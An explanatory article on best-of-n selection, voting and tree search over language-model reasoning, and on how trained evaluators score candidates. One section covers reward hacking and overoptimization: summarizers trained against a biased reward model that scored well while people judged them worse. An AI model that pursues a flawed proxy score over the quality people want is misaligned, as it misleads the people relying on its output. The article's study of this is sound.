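# Tree search and best-of-n selection over language-model reasoning: how learned evaluators choose, and when they are exploited

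## Generating, scoring and selecting reasoning paths

Best-of-n selection and tree search improve a language model's answers without changing the model. The model writes many attempts at one problem, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns one that scored well. In best-of-n, the model writes the attempts independently, and the evaluator scores them once all are complete. In tree search, the evaluator scores unfinished attempts, and the system uses those scores to choose which ones the model extends. Researchers group both methods under "test-time scaling", which means spending more computation on answering a question rather than on training.

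The *generator*, which papers also call the policy, is the language model that writes the reasoning paths. A *candidate* is one complete path with its final answer, and a *prefix* is a path that stops at some earlier step. The *evaluator* is the program or model that scores them. It can be, for example, a program that runs unit tests or a second language model with a grading prompt, but often it is a model trained to score. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two common kinds of trained evaluator: outcome reward models, which give a whole solution one score, and process reward models, which score it step by step.

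Evaluators make mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favors answers they have overrated as well as correct ones. Much of the research on these methods examines when this effect matters and when extra candidates simply lead to more right answers.

### Where different candidates come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit $\ell_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the system draws the next token with probability

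$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. If the logits of two tokens differ by 1, the likelier token is drawn 2.7 times as often as the other at $T=1$ and 7.4 times as often at $T=0.5$. At temperature zero the system always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding, and a rerun gives the same text, barring small numerical differences. Above zero, two runs eventually draw different tokens, and all later tokens depend on that difference.

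The differences matter most when the model writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer, because then a different token can start a different method. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of finding the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and wrongly answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

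Sampling does not make an individual reasoning chain more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, on a set of algebra questions. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, and a single sample scored about 19.7%. Accuracy passed the greedy figure only when they drew several samples and chose among them, reaching about 25% with five.

### Ranking finished candidates or steering unfinished ones

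A system can apply the evaluator during generation or only after it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, with complete candidates as its leaves. If the system waits until the generator has reached $n$ leaves before comparing them, the candidates are generated independently, and a scoring error can affect only the final choice.

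Alternatively, the system can score prefixes and spend the remaining computation on the promising ones. This saves the tokens that hopeless paths would have used. But evaluation becomes harder, because a useful score must predict how well the generator will complete the prefix. Some mistakes also become irreversible. As Hariri and colleagues point out, once the search has discarded every prefix that leads to a correct solution, no later computation can recover one. Search algorithms of this kind, such as beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, usually end with several complete candidates, so they also need a rule for the final choice.

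### Three rules for choosing

Let the candidates have final answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The survey by Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI Act II*, sets out the three standard rules. *Best-of-n* returns the candidate with the highest score,

$$i^* = \arg\max_i s_i .$$

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common answer. *Score-weighted voting* adds up the scores behind each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest sum:

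$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i .$$

("Majority" is loose usage. The winner needs more votes than any rival, which may be well under half.)

An invented case with six candidates shows how the rules come apart.

| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.91 |
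| 5 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.40 |

Best-of-n returns 20 because candidate 4 has the highest score, 0.91. Majority voting returns 18, which has three votes against two for 20 and one for 24. Weighted voting also returns 18, because the scores for 18 sum to 1.75 (0.62 + 0.58 + 0.55) and those for 20 sum to 1.21 (0.91 + 0.30).

If 18 is correct, candidate 4 is a bad solution with an inflated score, and best-of-n has selected the evaluator's worst error. If 20 is correct, the evaluator has given a high score to a good solution that the generator reaches only a third of the time, and both votes have discarded it. Xia and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. Scoring can select a rare right answer but depends heavily on the scorer, while voting is more robust but has a firmer upper limit on its performance.

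The ceiling is easy to make precise. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the generator gives its most common answer, and $p_2, p_3,\dots$ the probabilities of the others. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* contains the bound

$$\Pr(\text{the vote returns answer 1}) \;\ge\; 1-\sum_{k\ge 2} e^{-n\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k}\right)^2}.$$

As the number of candidates grows, voting converges on the generator's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. If the proportions in the table are the generator's true rates (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6), a vote over 300 candidates returns 18 with a probability above 99%. If the correct answer is 20, each additional candidate makes the vote less likely to return it.

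Weighting votes by score reduces the advantage of frequent answers over better but rarer ones, but doesn't remove it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case weighted voting has a constant shortfall as $n$ grows, even when the scores are exactly right. For example, if an excellent answer with weight 1 appears once in twenty candidates and a mediocre one with weight 0.5 appears ten times, the mediocre answer wins by 5 to 1.

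Weighted voting, unlike best-of-n, is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Cubing every score in the table keeps the candidates in the same order, so best-of-n still returns 20, but the sums become 0.60 for 18 and 0.78 for 20, which changes the weighted vote from 18 to 20. Averaging the original scores behind each answer instead of adding them also changes the result to 20 (0.58 for 18 against 0.605 for 20). Wang and colleagues compared sums and averages on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using the generator's own length-adjusted probabilities as weights. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, sums gave 74.1% accuracy and averages gave 22.1%. Averaging discards the number of votes for each answer, which carried nearly all the information.

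The gain from weighting votes with a trained evaluator's scores varies, and with recent generators it can be very small. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) compares plain and weighted voting on the same 64 candidates per problem, using an open 7-billion-parameter process reward model for the weights. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the generator, weighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 87.5% on the 2025 AIME competition and from 65.0% to 67.5% on the HMMT competition. The AIME gain is one more correct answer out of 120, since the competition has 30 problems a year and the experiment had four runs. With another generator, weighting made no difference on AIME and lowered accuracy slightly on a set of graduate-level science questions.

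Both votes need a way to tell whether two answers are the same. For example, $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ are equal but look different. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that comparing every pair symbolically can take as long as generating the text. A summary or an essay has no short final answer to count. Best-of-n doesn't need one, which helps explain why it was used for summaries before it was applied to mathematics.

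### Proxy score and true reward

The evaluator's output is a *proxy score*. The *true reward* is the quality people actually want, such as a correct answer or a summary that readers find good. An early and well-documented case of a gap between the two is in the OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the choice.

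The reward model did well by the standard of human agreement, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary in a way that made it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. If such a model picks the best of 500 summaries, the winner will probably be both good and longer than it should be, because quality and length both raise the score. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy score through errors like this one instead of through better work. It doesn't require intent, only strong selection on a flawed score. *Overoptimization* is the range in which selecting harder still raises the proxy score while the true reward falls.

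To find that range, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several summarizers against an earlier version of the reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

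That experiment changed the generator's weights. Stiennon and colleagues also tried selection at answer time, which leaves the weights unchanged. They sampled $n$ summaries at temperature 0.7, scored them and kept the top one. They described this procedure as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training" and ran it with $n$ from 8 to 512.

Best-of-n can only return text that the generator would sometimes have written unaided, and it raises the probability of any given output by at most a factor of $n$. It also leaves the generator unchanged, whereas training makes high-scoring outputs, including those that score high by mistake, more common in all later answers. The next round of training then builds on these outputs.

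The *KL divergence* is a standard measure of how far the new distribution of outputs is from the generator's original one. For best-of-n it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.2 for 8 candidates and 5.2 for 512. The reinforcement-learned summarizers that the paper lists range from 1.8 to 19, and reaching 19 by selection alone would take nearly half a billion candidates per summary. Selection therefore tends to shift the distribution less than reinforcement learning does, though equal divergences may not do equal damage. Selection also requires generating $n$ candidates for every answer.

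Even a gentler method can select too aggressively, and how much selection is useful depends on the quality of the score. In the same study, human preference for the summaries picked by best-of-n peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they were scored by ROUGE than when they were scored by the reward models. ROUGE is an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary.

### School mathematics, 2021 and 2022

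The step from summaries to reasoning is also history by now. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, about 8,500 problems that a bright middle-school student can solve, along with a trained evaluator that they called a verifier. The recipe had three stages:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems, for only two passes through the data, because further passes made its samples too alike.
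2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct.

At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions per problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that produced only one solution per problem.

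Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions only by their final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct in the verifier's training data. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates until about 400 per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that happen to score very well, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer partly fixed this. Three to five voters worked best with 100 candidates, and around 30 worked best with 3,200.

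*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) estimated, from what it acknowledged was a naive extrapolation, that fine-tuning alone would need a model of $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and a separately trained verifier. Better training data accounted for much of the improvement, raising the Phi-1.5 generator from 44.6% to 68.2%, and the verifier added the last 13 points.

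The next method, majority voting, used no evaluator. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per problem and took the most common answer, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier result, from a 175-billion-parameter model with a trained verifier, was 55%. The generators differ too much for a fair comparison, but the voting result set a baseline that any evaluator has to beat. Ranking samples by the generator's own probability helped far less than voting. According to the paper, the length-adjusted probabilities of the different chains were similar, so they were little help in identifying the correct one. An evaluator is therefore worth using only if it adds information that those probabilities lack.

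### Whether a correct candidate exists, and whether it gets picked

A system that selects among candidates can fail in two ways. The pool may contain no correct candidate, in which case no evaluator can help. Or a correct candidate is there and the selection rule returns a different one. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate among $k$ is the *coverage*, or pass@k, and final accuracy is a product:

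$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \Pr(\text{a correct candidate is picked} \mid \text{one exists}).$$

Sampling more candidates never lowers coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct. The probability that the evaluator selects a correct candidate when one exists is 1 with a single candidate, and generally falls as wrong candidates join the pool. The accuracy of the selected answer is the product of these two probabilities, so more sampling can raise or lower it.

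Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 responses to each of 120 recent competition problems from each of 20 model configurations. The configuration with the best single-response accuracy, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, was right 75.6% of the time with one response. With 80 responses, at least one was correct for 110 of the 120 problems, a coverage of 91.7%. Majority voting chose the correct answer for 94 of those 110 problems and missed the other 16. Its accuracy was only about three percentage points higher than that of a single response, despite using 80 times as many responses. Choosing the response with the highest average token probability lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 65.8% as the pool grew from 1 to 80 responses, even though coverage rose throughout.

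A stronger evaluator narrows the gap between coverage and accuracy after selection but does not close it. On 186 newer competition problems, Hariri and colleagues had a Qwen3.6 model grade each response without seeing the reference answer, then selected the highest-graded one. For responses from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort, coverage was 91.9% and accuracy after selection was 75.8%. For Qwen3.6's own responses, the figures were 94.6% and 86.6%.

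Coverage can also be misleading, because it usually counts a candidate as correct if the final answer matches. Xia and colleagues note that mathematical solutions can reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, just as code can pass its unit tests but fail further ones. With eighty attempts, there are many chances for this to happen. In tree search, coverage also depends on the evaluator, because its scores for prefixes determine which candidates are generated. A bad enough evaluator can therefore lower coverage before the final selection.

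## How tree search over reasoning steps works

The root of a search tree is the problem itself. Every other node is a prefix of a solution, each edge adds one reasoning step, and each leaf is a finished answer. A single chain of thought is one path from root to leaf, and the candidates in best-of-n are separate paths that share only the root. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes best-of-n as beam search with a depth of one, because its only step is the whole solution.

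The system builds only part of the tree. It *expands* a node by having the generator write one or more next steps, which become the node's children, and then decides which node to expand next. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* that to return to an earlier node, the system only has to paste the earlier text back into the model's input. In other planning problems, a program often needs a model of the environment before it can undo a move.

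### How long a step should be

A step can be a token, a sentence or line of working, or an entire solution. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares the first two. A system that branches at tokens can in principle consider every option, because the vocabulary is finite, but a 300-token solution then needs a tree 300 levels deep. Branching at sentences makes the tree much shallower, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the system samples a few and drops the duplicates. In the paper's main setup, the set of sampled sentences at each node stays fixed, so if it doesn't include the right next step, further search below that node won't produce it.

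They set these limits for five tasks. The last column, calculated from the limits, gives the number of leaves a tree would have if every node had the maximum number of children and every path ran to full depth.

| Task | Step | Maximum children | Maximum depth | Leaves in a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | Sentence | 6 | 8 | 1.7 million |
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | Sentence | 20 | 4 | 160,000 |
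| PrOntoQA (logical deduction) | Sentence | 6 | 15 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Chess endgames | Sentence | 5 | 50 | 9 × 10³⁴ |
| Text that people prefer | Token | 50 | 64 | 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

Step size also affects how well an evaluator can judge a prefix. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) advise making steps small enough for the model to write several good and different ones, but large enough for it to tell whether they help. A single added token, for example, rarely gives much evidence of whether a proof will work.

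*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each node is a complete solution and each edge is a rewrite of one solution into another. The evaluator then only has to grade finished work, which suits programs that come with tests. However, each edge requires generating as much text as a full answer, and the feedback doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

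### Level by level, branch by branch, or best first

A small invented tree shows how the basic algorithms differ. The generator has three possible first steps, and each leads to two finished answers. An evaluator has scored every step and answer. The correct answer is C1.

| First step | Score | Finished answers below it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | A1 (0.4), A2 (0.3) |
| B | 0.6 | B1 (0.9), B2 (0.5) |
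| C | 0.2 | C1 (0.95), C2 (0.1) |

*Breadth-first search* expands every node at one level before going to the next.

```
level = [problem]
repeat until all paths are finished:
    level = every next step of every prefix in level
return the answer with the highest score
```

It finds C1 because it searches every branch. With six children per node and eight levels, it would have to score 1.7 million answers to one school problem. Practical versions therefore keep only the best few prefixes at each level, which makes them a form of beam search.

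*Depth-first search* follows one branch to its end and backs out when the branch looks hopeless.

```
search(prefix):
    if prefix is finished: return it
    for each next step, highest score first:
        if its score is above the threshold:
            answer = search(prefix + step)
            if there is an answer: return it
    return nothing, so the parent tries its next child
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the search enters A, rejects both answers there, backtracks to the root, enters B and returns B1. With a threshold of 0.35, it accepts A1 and stops. The result depends heavily on the threshold, which somebody has to choose in advance.

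*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of all unexpanded prefixes, at whatever depth, and always takes the one with the highest score.

```
frontier = [problem]
repeat:
    remove the highest-scored prefix from frontier
    if it is finished: return it
    add its next steps to frontier
```

The search expands A, finds nothing there better than B's 0.6, expands B and returns B1. Switching between branches like this requires scores that are comparable at every depth. If the evaluator multiplies the scores of individual steps, ten good steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and the search will abandon that nearly complete solution for a mediocre first step at 0.65.

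A related classical method, A\*, adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates the well-known guarantee that A\* finds the best solution, whenever one exists, if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. For reasoning, that would require an evaluator that never underrates a prefix leading to the best answer. The score of 0.2 for step C underrates such a prefix, and nothing in the training of a language-model evaluator rules out this kind of error.

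### Beam search and lookahead

Beam search fixes the amount of work per level. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this version, with a process reward model as the evaluator:

```
beams = N sampled first steps
repeat until all are finished, for at most 40 rounds:
    score every beam
    keep the best N/M
    beams = M sampled next steps from each survivor
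choose the final answer by score-weighted voting
```

With N = 16 and M = 4, four prefixes survive each round and each gets four continuations. The generator produces about as much text as it would for 16 independent solutions, but the evaluator runs at every step instead of once at the end. Snell and colleagues call M the "beam width", while Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, use that term for the number of surviving prefixes.

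On the invented tree, a beam search with two survivors keeps A and B, permanently discards C after one low score, and returns B1. The final candidates are also not fully independent, because all four survivors of a later round can descend from the same first step. If they do, all 16 candidates share any mistake in that step.

*Lookahead search* leaves the loop alone and changes only how it scores a prefix:

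```
score(prefix):
    continue prefix for up to k steps at temperature 0
    return the evaluator's score at the end of the continuation
```

The system judges each prefix by its continuation. If the generator's likeliest continuations of A, B and C are A1, B1 and C1, a one-step lookahead scores A, B and C at 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The search now keeps B and C, and returns C1. Ordinary beam search has a lookahead of k = 0 steps. Snell and colleagues count the compute as N × (k+1) solutions, so a three-step lookahead uses four times as much compute as ordinary beam search.

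They regard lookahead as a simplified Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. They argue that exploration mainly serves to learn which positions are good, which a trained evaluator has already learned. This argument depends on how accurate the evaluator is. If it underrates a good prefix, exploration might bring the search back to that prefix.

### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts*, the best-known early system of this kind, used GPT-4 both to generate the steps, which the paper calls thoughts, and to rate the resulting partial solutions. It therefore needed no trained evaluator.

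The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), then 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is a step, so the tree is three levels deep.

At every node, the system showed GPT-4 the remaining numbers and asked it to list several possible next equations in one reply. Yao and colleagues used a single reply because short steps sampled separately tend to repeat one another. For longer steps, such as a plan for an essay, they sampled each candidate separately and relied on the randomness of sampling for variety.

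The system then used a different prompt to have GPT-4 judge whether the numbers left after each proposed step could still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The prompt encouraged quick trials (5, 5 and 14 work because they add up to 24) and rough judgments of size (1, 2 and 3 are too small). The system collected three verdicts for each step, kept the five best prefixes and moved to the next level.

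On 100 of the harder games from a puzzle website, the success rates were:

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Tree, keeping 1 prefix per level | 45% |
| Tree, keeping 5 prefixes per level | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already made the game unwinnable with their first equation, and a model writing straight through cannot go back and change it. Even a perfect selector choosing among 100 independent chains would have solved only 49% of the games. According to the appendix of *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), the tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game and 100 chains about 6,700, although the tree cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

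The appendix also shows that better proposals helped much more than better ratings. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, tree search solved 19% of problems. Using GPT-4 only for rating raised this to 31%, and using it only for proposing raised it to 64%.

But partial solutions to the Game of 24 are unusually easy to evaluate, because the remaining numbers contain everything relevant and a few sums often show whether they can still make 24. The paper's crossword experiment was harder. The system ran a depth-first search over 20 small puzzles and abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right, compared with about 16% for a chain of thought, and completed four puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it contained a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum" that GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda".

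Yao and colleagues then turned pruning off. The search found correct solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. But it returned only one of those four solutions, and the share of correct words fell to 41.5%. The faulty ratings had therefore made the search miss some solutions, but with a limited number of steps it still did better using them. Removing backtracking instead left only 20% of the words correct.

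The system could also compare prefixes instead of rating them one at a time. For a creative writing task, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Human judges compared 100 pairs of passages and preferred the tree-search passage in 41 and the chain-of-thought passage in 21. School mathematics had less room for improvement, and accuracy on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions rose from 86% to 90%.

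Yao and colleagues ran these experiments in May 2023, so the 4% baseline describes GPT-4 as it was then. Developers have since trained models to try alternatives and correct themselves within one long chain of thought. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls this internal test-time scaling and uses "external" for sampling and search guided by a separate evaluator. The jump from 4% to 74% is therefore a poor guide to how much external tree search would improve a current model.

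### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search scores a prefix once and acts on the result. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) keeps revising its opinion of a prefix as it sees how the continuations turn out. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go in the 2000s, and it later became a core part of DeepMind's Go programs. It repeats four operations:

```
repeat for a fixed number of iterations:
    select:    start at the root and keep moving to the child
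               that the selection rule ranks highest,
               until reaching a node without children
    expand:    have the generator write several next steps there
    roll out:  continue one of them to a finished answer; score it
    back up:   for every node on the path, add 1 to its visit count
               and include the new score in its average
return an answer from the tree
```

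The selection rule has to balance two aims. Returning to the branch with the best average makes use of what the search has learned, but a branch with one bad result may only have been unlucky. In the form that Kim and colleagues adapt from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, the search moves to the child with the largest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

$Q$ is the average score of the rollouts that have passed through the child. $P$ is the child's prior, the probability the generator assigns to that step. $N$ is the number of visits to the parent, and $n$ is the number to the child. The constant $c$ sets the weight on exploration.

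For example, a parent might have four visits and two children, with $c = 1$. Child A has a mean of 0.6, a prior of 0.5 and three visits. Child B has a mean of 0.4, the same prior and one visit.

$$A:\; 0.6 + 0.5\cdot\frac{\sqrt4}{1+3} = 0.85 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.4 + 0.5\cdot\frac{\sqrt4}{1+1} = 0.90$$

The search visits B next, even though A has the better average, because B has had fewer visits. Suppose the rollout from B scores 0.2. B's mean falls to 0.3 over two visits, the parent's count rises to five, and the values become 0.88 for A and 0.67 for B, so the next visit goes to A. If the rollout had scored 0.8, B's mean would have risen to 0.6 and its value to 0.97, and the next visit would have gone to B again.

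The prior can override this. If the generator had given A a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.1, the first comparison would have been 1.05 against 0.50, and B would have received its second visit much later. This saves computation when the generator's probabilities are sound, but it delays finding the correct step when the generator gives that step a low probability.

An older rule, UCT, has no prior. It adds $c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ to the average. This term is infinite for an unvisited child, so the search must try every child once before it can return to any of them. The prior-based rule allows the search to leave an unlikely child unvisited indefinitely, which helps when every visit requires generating text. Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics and $c$ between 1 and 4.

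Many systems shorten or skip the rollout. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a trained value function scores the new node immediately, and the search backs up that estimate. This avoids the computation needed to finish the solution, but the estimate is based on incomplete work, and any error in it enters the averages of all the nodes above. After several simulations, their AlphaZero-style version picks one step, favoring those with more visits, and cannot return to earlier steps. Another version starts every simulation from the root, which lets it make good use of more computation.

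### Averages, maxima and the final answer

The back-up step can take the maximum of the rollout scores instead of the average, which can change which branch ranks higher. For example, if branch X's three rollouts scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and branch Y's three rollouts each scored 0.5, then Y has the higher average (0.5 against 0.4) but X has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.5).

If the scores come from a reliable test, it makes sense to take a branch's maximum score, because one correct solution is enough even if other attempts fail. If they come from a fallible evaluator, the highest score may simply be the evaluator's largest error so far. Averaging dilutes such an error, but it also lowers the score of a good branch that contains some failures. According to Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey, practice roughly follows this logic. Mathematics systems guided by learned scores usually average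 or sum, and code systems with executable tests usually take the maximum. For answers built from retrieved documents, some systems take the minimum, since one unsupported step can ruin the conclusion.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas for school mathematics. The system averages the step rewards along each continuation, so that solutions don't score higher just for being longer, and then picks the continuation with the highest average.

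After the last iteration, the system must choose an answer. It can walk down from the root, always taking the child with the highest average reward. It can also take the leaf it visited most often, or return the single path with the highest reward, which Hao and colleagues found often worked best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fourth option for agents, taking the most-visited first action. Visit counts are harder to distort with one abnormally high score, because a node gets many visits only if its average stays high. Returning the highest-reward path amounts to best-of-n over the paths in the tree, so it is just as vulnerable to one overrated answer.

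### How text differs from a board game

Much of the confidence in MCTS comes from Go and chess, where the search has two advantages that it lacks with text. The rules determine every legal move, so the best move is always among a node's children. They also determine who has won, so every game the program plays to the end gives it a correct result to learn from.

In a reasoning tree, a node's children are the next steps that the generator wrote. Two of them may express the same idea in different words, in which case the search splits its visits between them and takes longer to estimate the value of each. A new question has no answer key, so the result that MCTS backs up from a leaf is usually an evaluator's score. More iterations then make the averages a better estimate of the evaluator's judgment, but not necessarily of whether the reasoning is correct.

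Tree search is easier over text than in a game because there is no opponent. In a game, the other player chooses every second move, so the search has to check whether they could refute a promising sequence. A reasoning system chooses every step itself. The 2025 survey by Wei and colleagues explains that tree search with language models is therefore a single-agent search for one good sequence.

### RAP and LATS

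RAP (Reasoning via Planning), by Hao and colleagues, was among the first systems to run MCTS over a language model's reasoning. LLaMA-33B both proposed actions and predicted the situation that would follow each one, which the paper calls acting as a world model. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, an action is an instruction such as "pick up the orange block", and the predicted situation is a description of where all the blocks would then be. The reward combined the model's probability for the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted situation met.

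With 20 iterations per puzzle, RAP solved every puzzle that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same model solved 17%, 2% and 0%. Keeping track of the blocks helped the model avoid illegal moves, and the search could recover when an early move blocked a later goal. In Blocksworld, a system can also check the state directly against the goal, which isn't possible in most reasoning problems.

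LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), by Zhou and colleagues, added feedback from outside the model. After each action, the system collects the environment's response, such as a web page or test output, and then has the model rate the node. It combines this rating with a bonus for actions that the model proposes repeatedly. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the system includes in later prompts.

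For programming tasks, every step in LATS is a complete program. With LATS, GPT-4 solved 92.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, compared with 80.1% when it answered directly. LATS used tests written by a language model during the search, and used the real tests only to grade the final program. The experiments on HotPotQA, which asks questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, are less realistic because the environment told the system whether each submitted answer was correct. Accuracy with GPT-3.5 was 63%, and it dropped to 37% without the model's ratings of nodes, so the ratings helped even though the system had perfect feedback on its answers.

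LATS also assumes that the agent can return to an earlier state. It can do so when generating text or shopping in a simulated store, but not after making a real purchase.

### Faster search

MCTS is slow because each iteration depends on the one before. Beam search can generate all the prefixes for a step at once, but it has to wait for all of them to finish before it can prune. Kim and colleagues found that MCTS with 12 rollouts used fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate than beam search with eight beams, but that hard problems could take a very long time.

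To fix this, they first run several rollouts of one search in parallel. Without an adjustment, the workers would all make the same choice. In the worked example above, a second worker that started before the first had finished would use the same numbers and also choose B. Kim and colleagues therefore count each unfinished rollout as a visit to both the parent and the child. With one worker already heading to B, the parent has five visits and B has two. B's value drops to 0.77 and A's rises to 0.88, so the second worker goes to A.

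They also stop a search early if a solution's score passes a threshold, or if no solution can still reach it. The second test works because a path's score is the product of its step scores, each at most 1, so the score can't rise as the path grows. Once every leaf is below the threshold, no continuation can reach it. This second condition is strict and stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, so Kim and colleagues relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step. The scheduler gives the freed capacity to other searches, especially those close to an acceptable score.

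The full system reduced the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with one-at-a-time MCTS. Kim and colleagues report that this did not sacrifice accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.8% with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and from 88.3% to 87.6% with Qwen2.5-14B. On the AMC 2023 competition, it fell from 57.5% to 55.0% with Llama and from 72.5% to 65.0% with Qwen. That set has only 40 problems, so the larger drop is three answers and could be chance. Still, both stopping rules rely on the evaluator's scores without checking them. An overrated wrong solution ends the search before it finds a better one, and an underrated correct path can lead the system to give up on a problem it was about to solve.

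## How evaluators are built, and what direct tests of them show

Best-of-n and tree search can only be as good as the scores they use. A trained evaluator is usually a language model adapted to output a number, and what that number means depends on the labels in the evaluator's training data.

### Learning from final answers

Developers train an *outcome reward model* (ORM) the way Cobbe and colleagues trained their GSM8K verifier, on sampled solutions labeled only by their final answers. The label $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the model's predicted probability $r$ to keep the cross-entropy loss low:

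$$-\big[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

The loss is near zero when $r$ is close to $y$, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. Nobody has to read the solutions, so producing the labels takes only computing time.

The GSM8K verifier makes a prediction after every token, and all tokens in a solution share one target, which is 1 if the solution ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sound opening of a solution that later goes wrong therefore gets the same 0 as the mistake. But if eight training solutions share an opening and three of them end correctly, the prediction with the lowest total loss at that point is 3/8. So the verifier learns to estimate, at every token, how often the generator succeeds from there, which makes it a value function. Ranking finished candidates uses only the prediction at the last token, but a tree search can also use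 the earlier ones.

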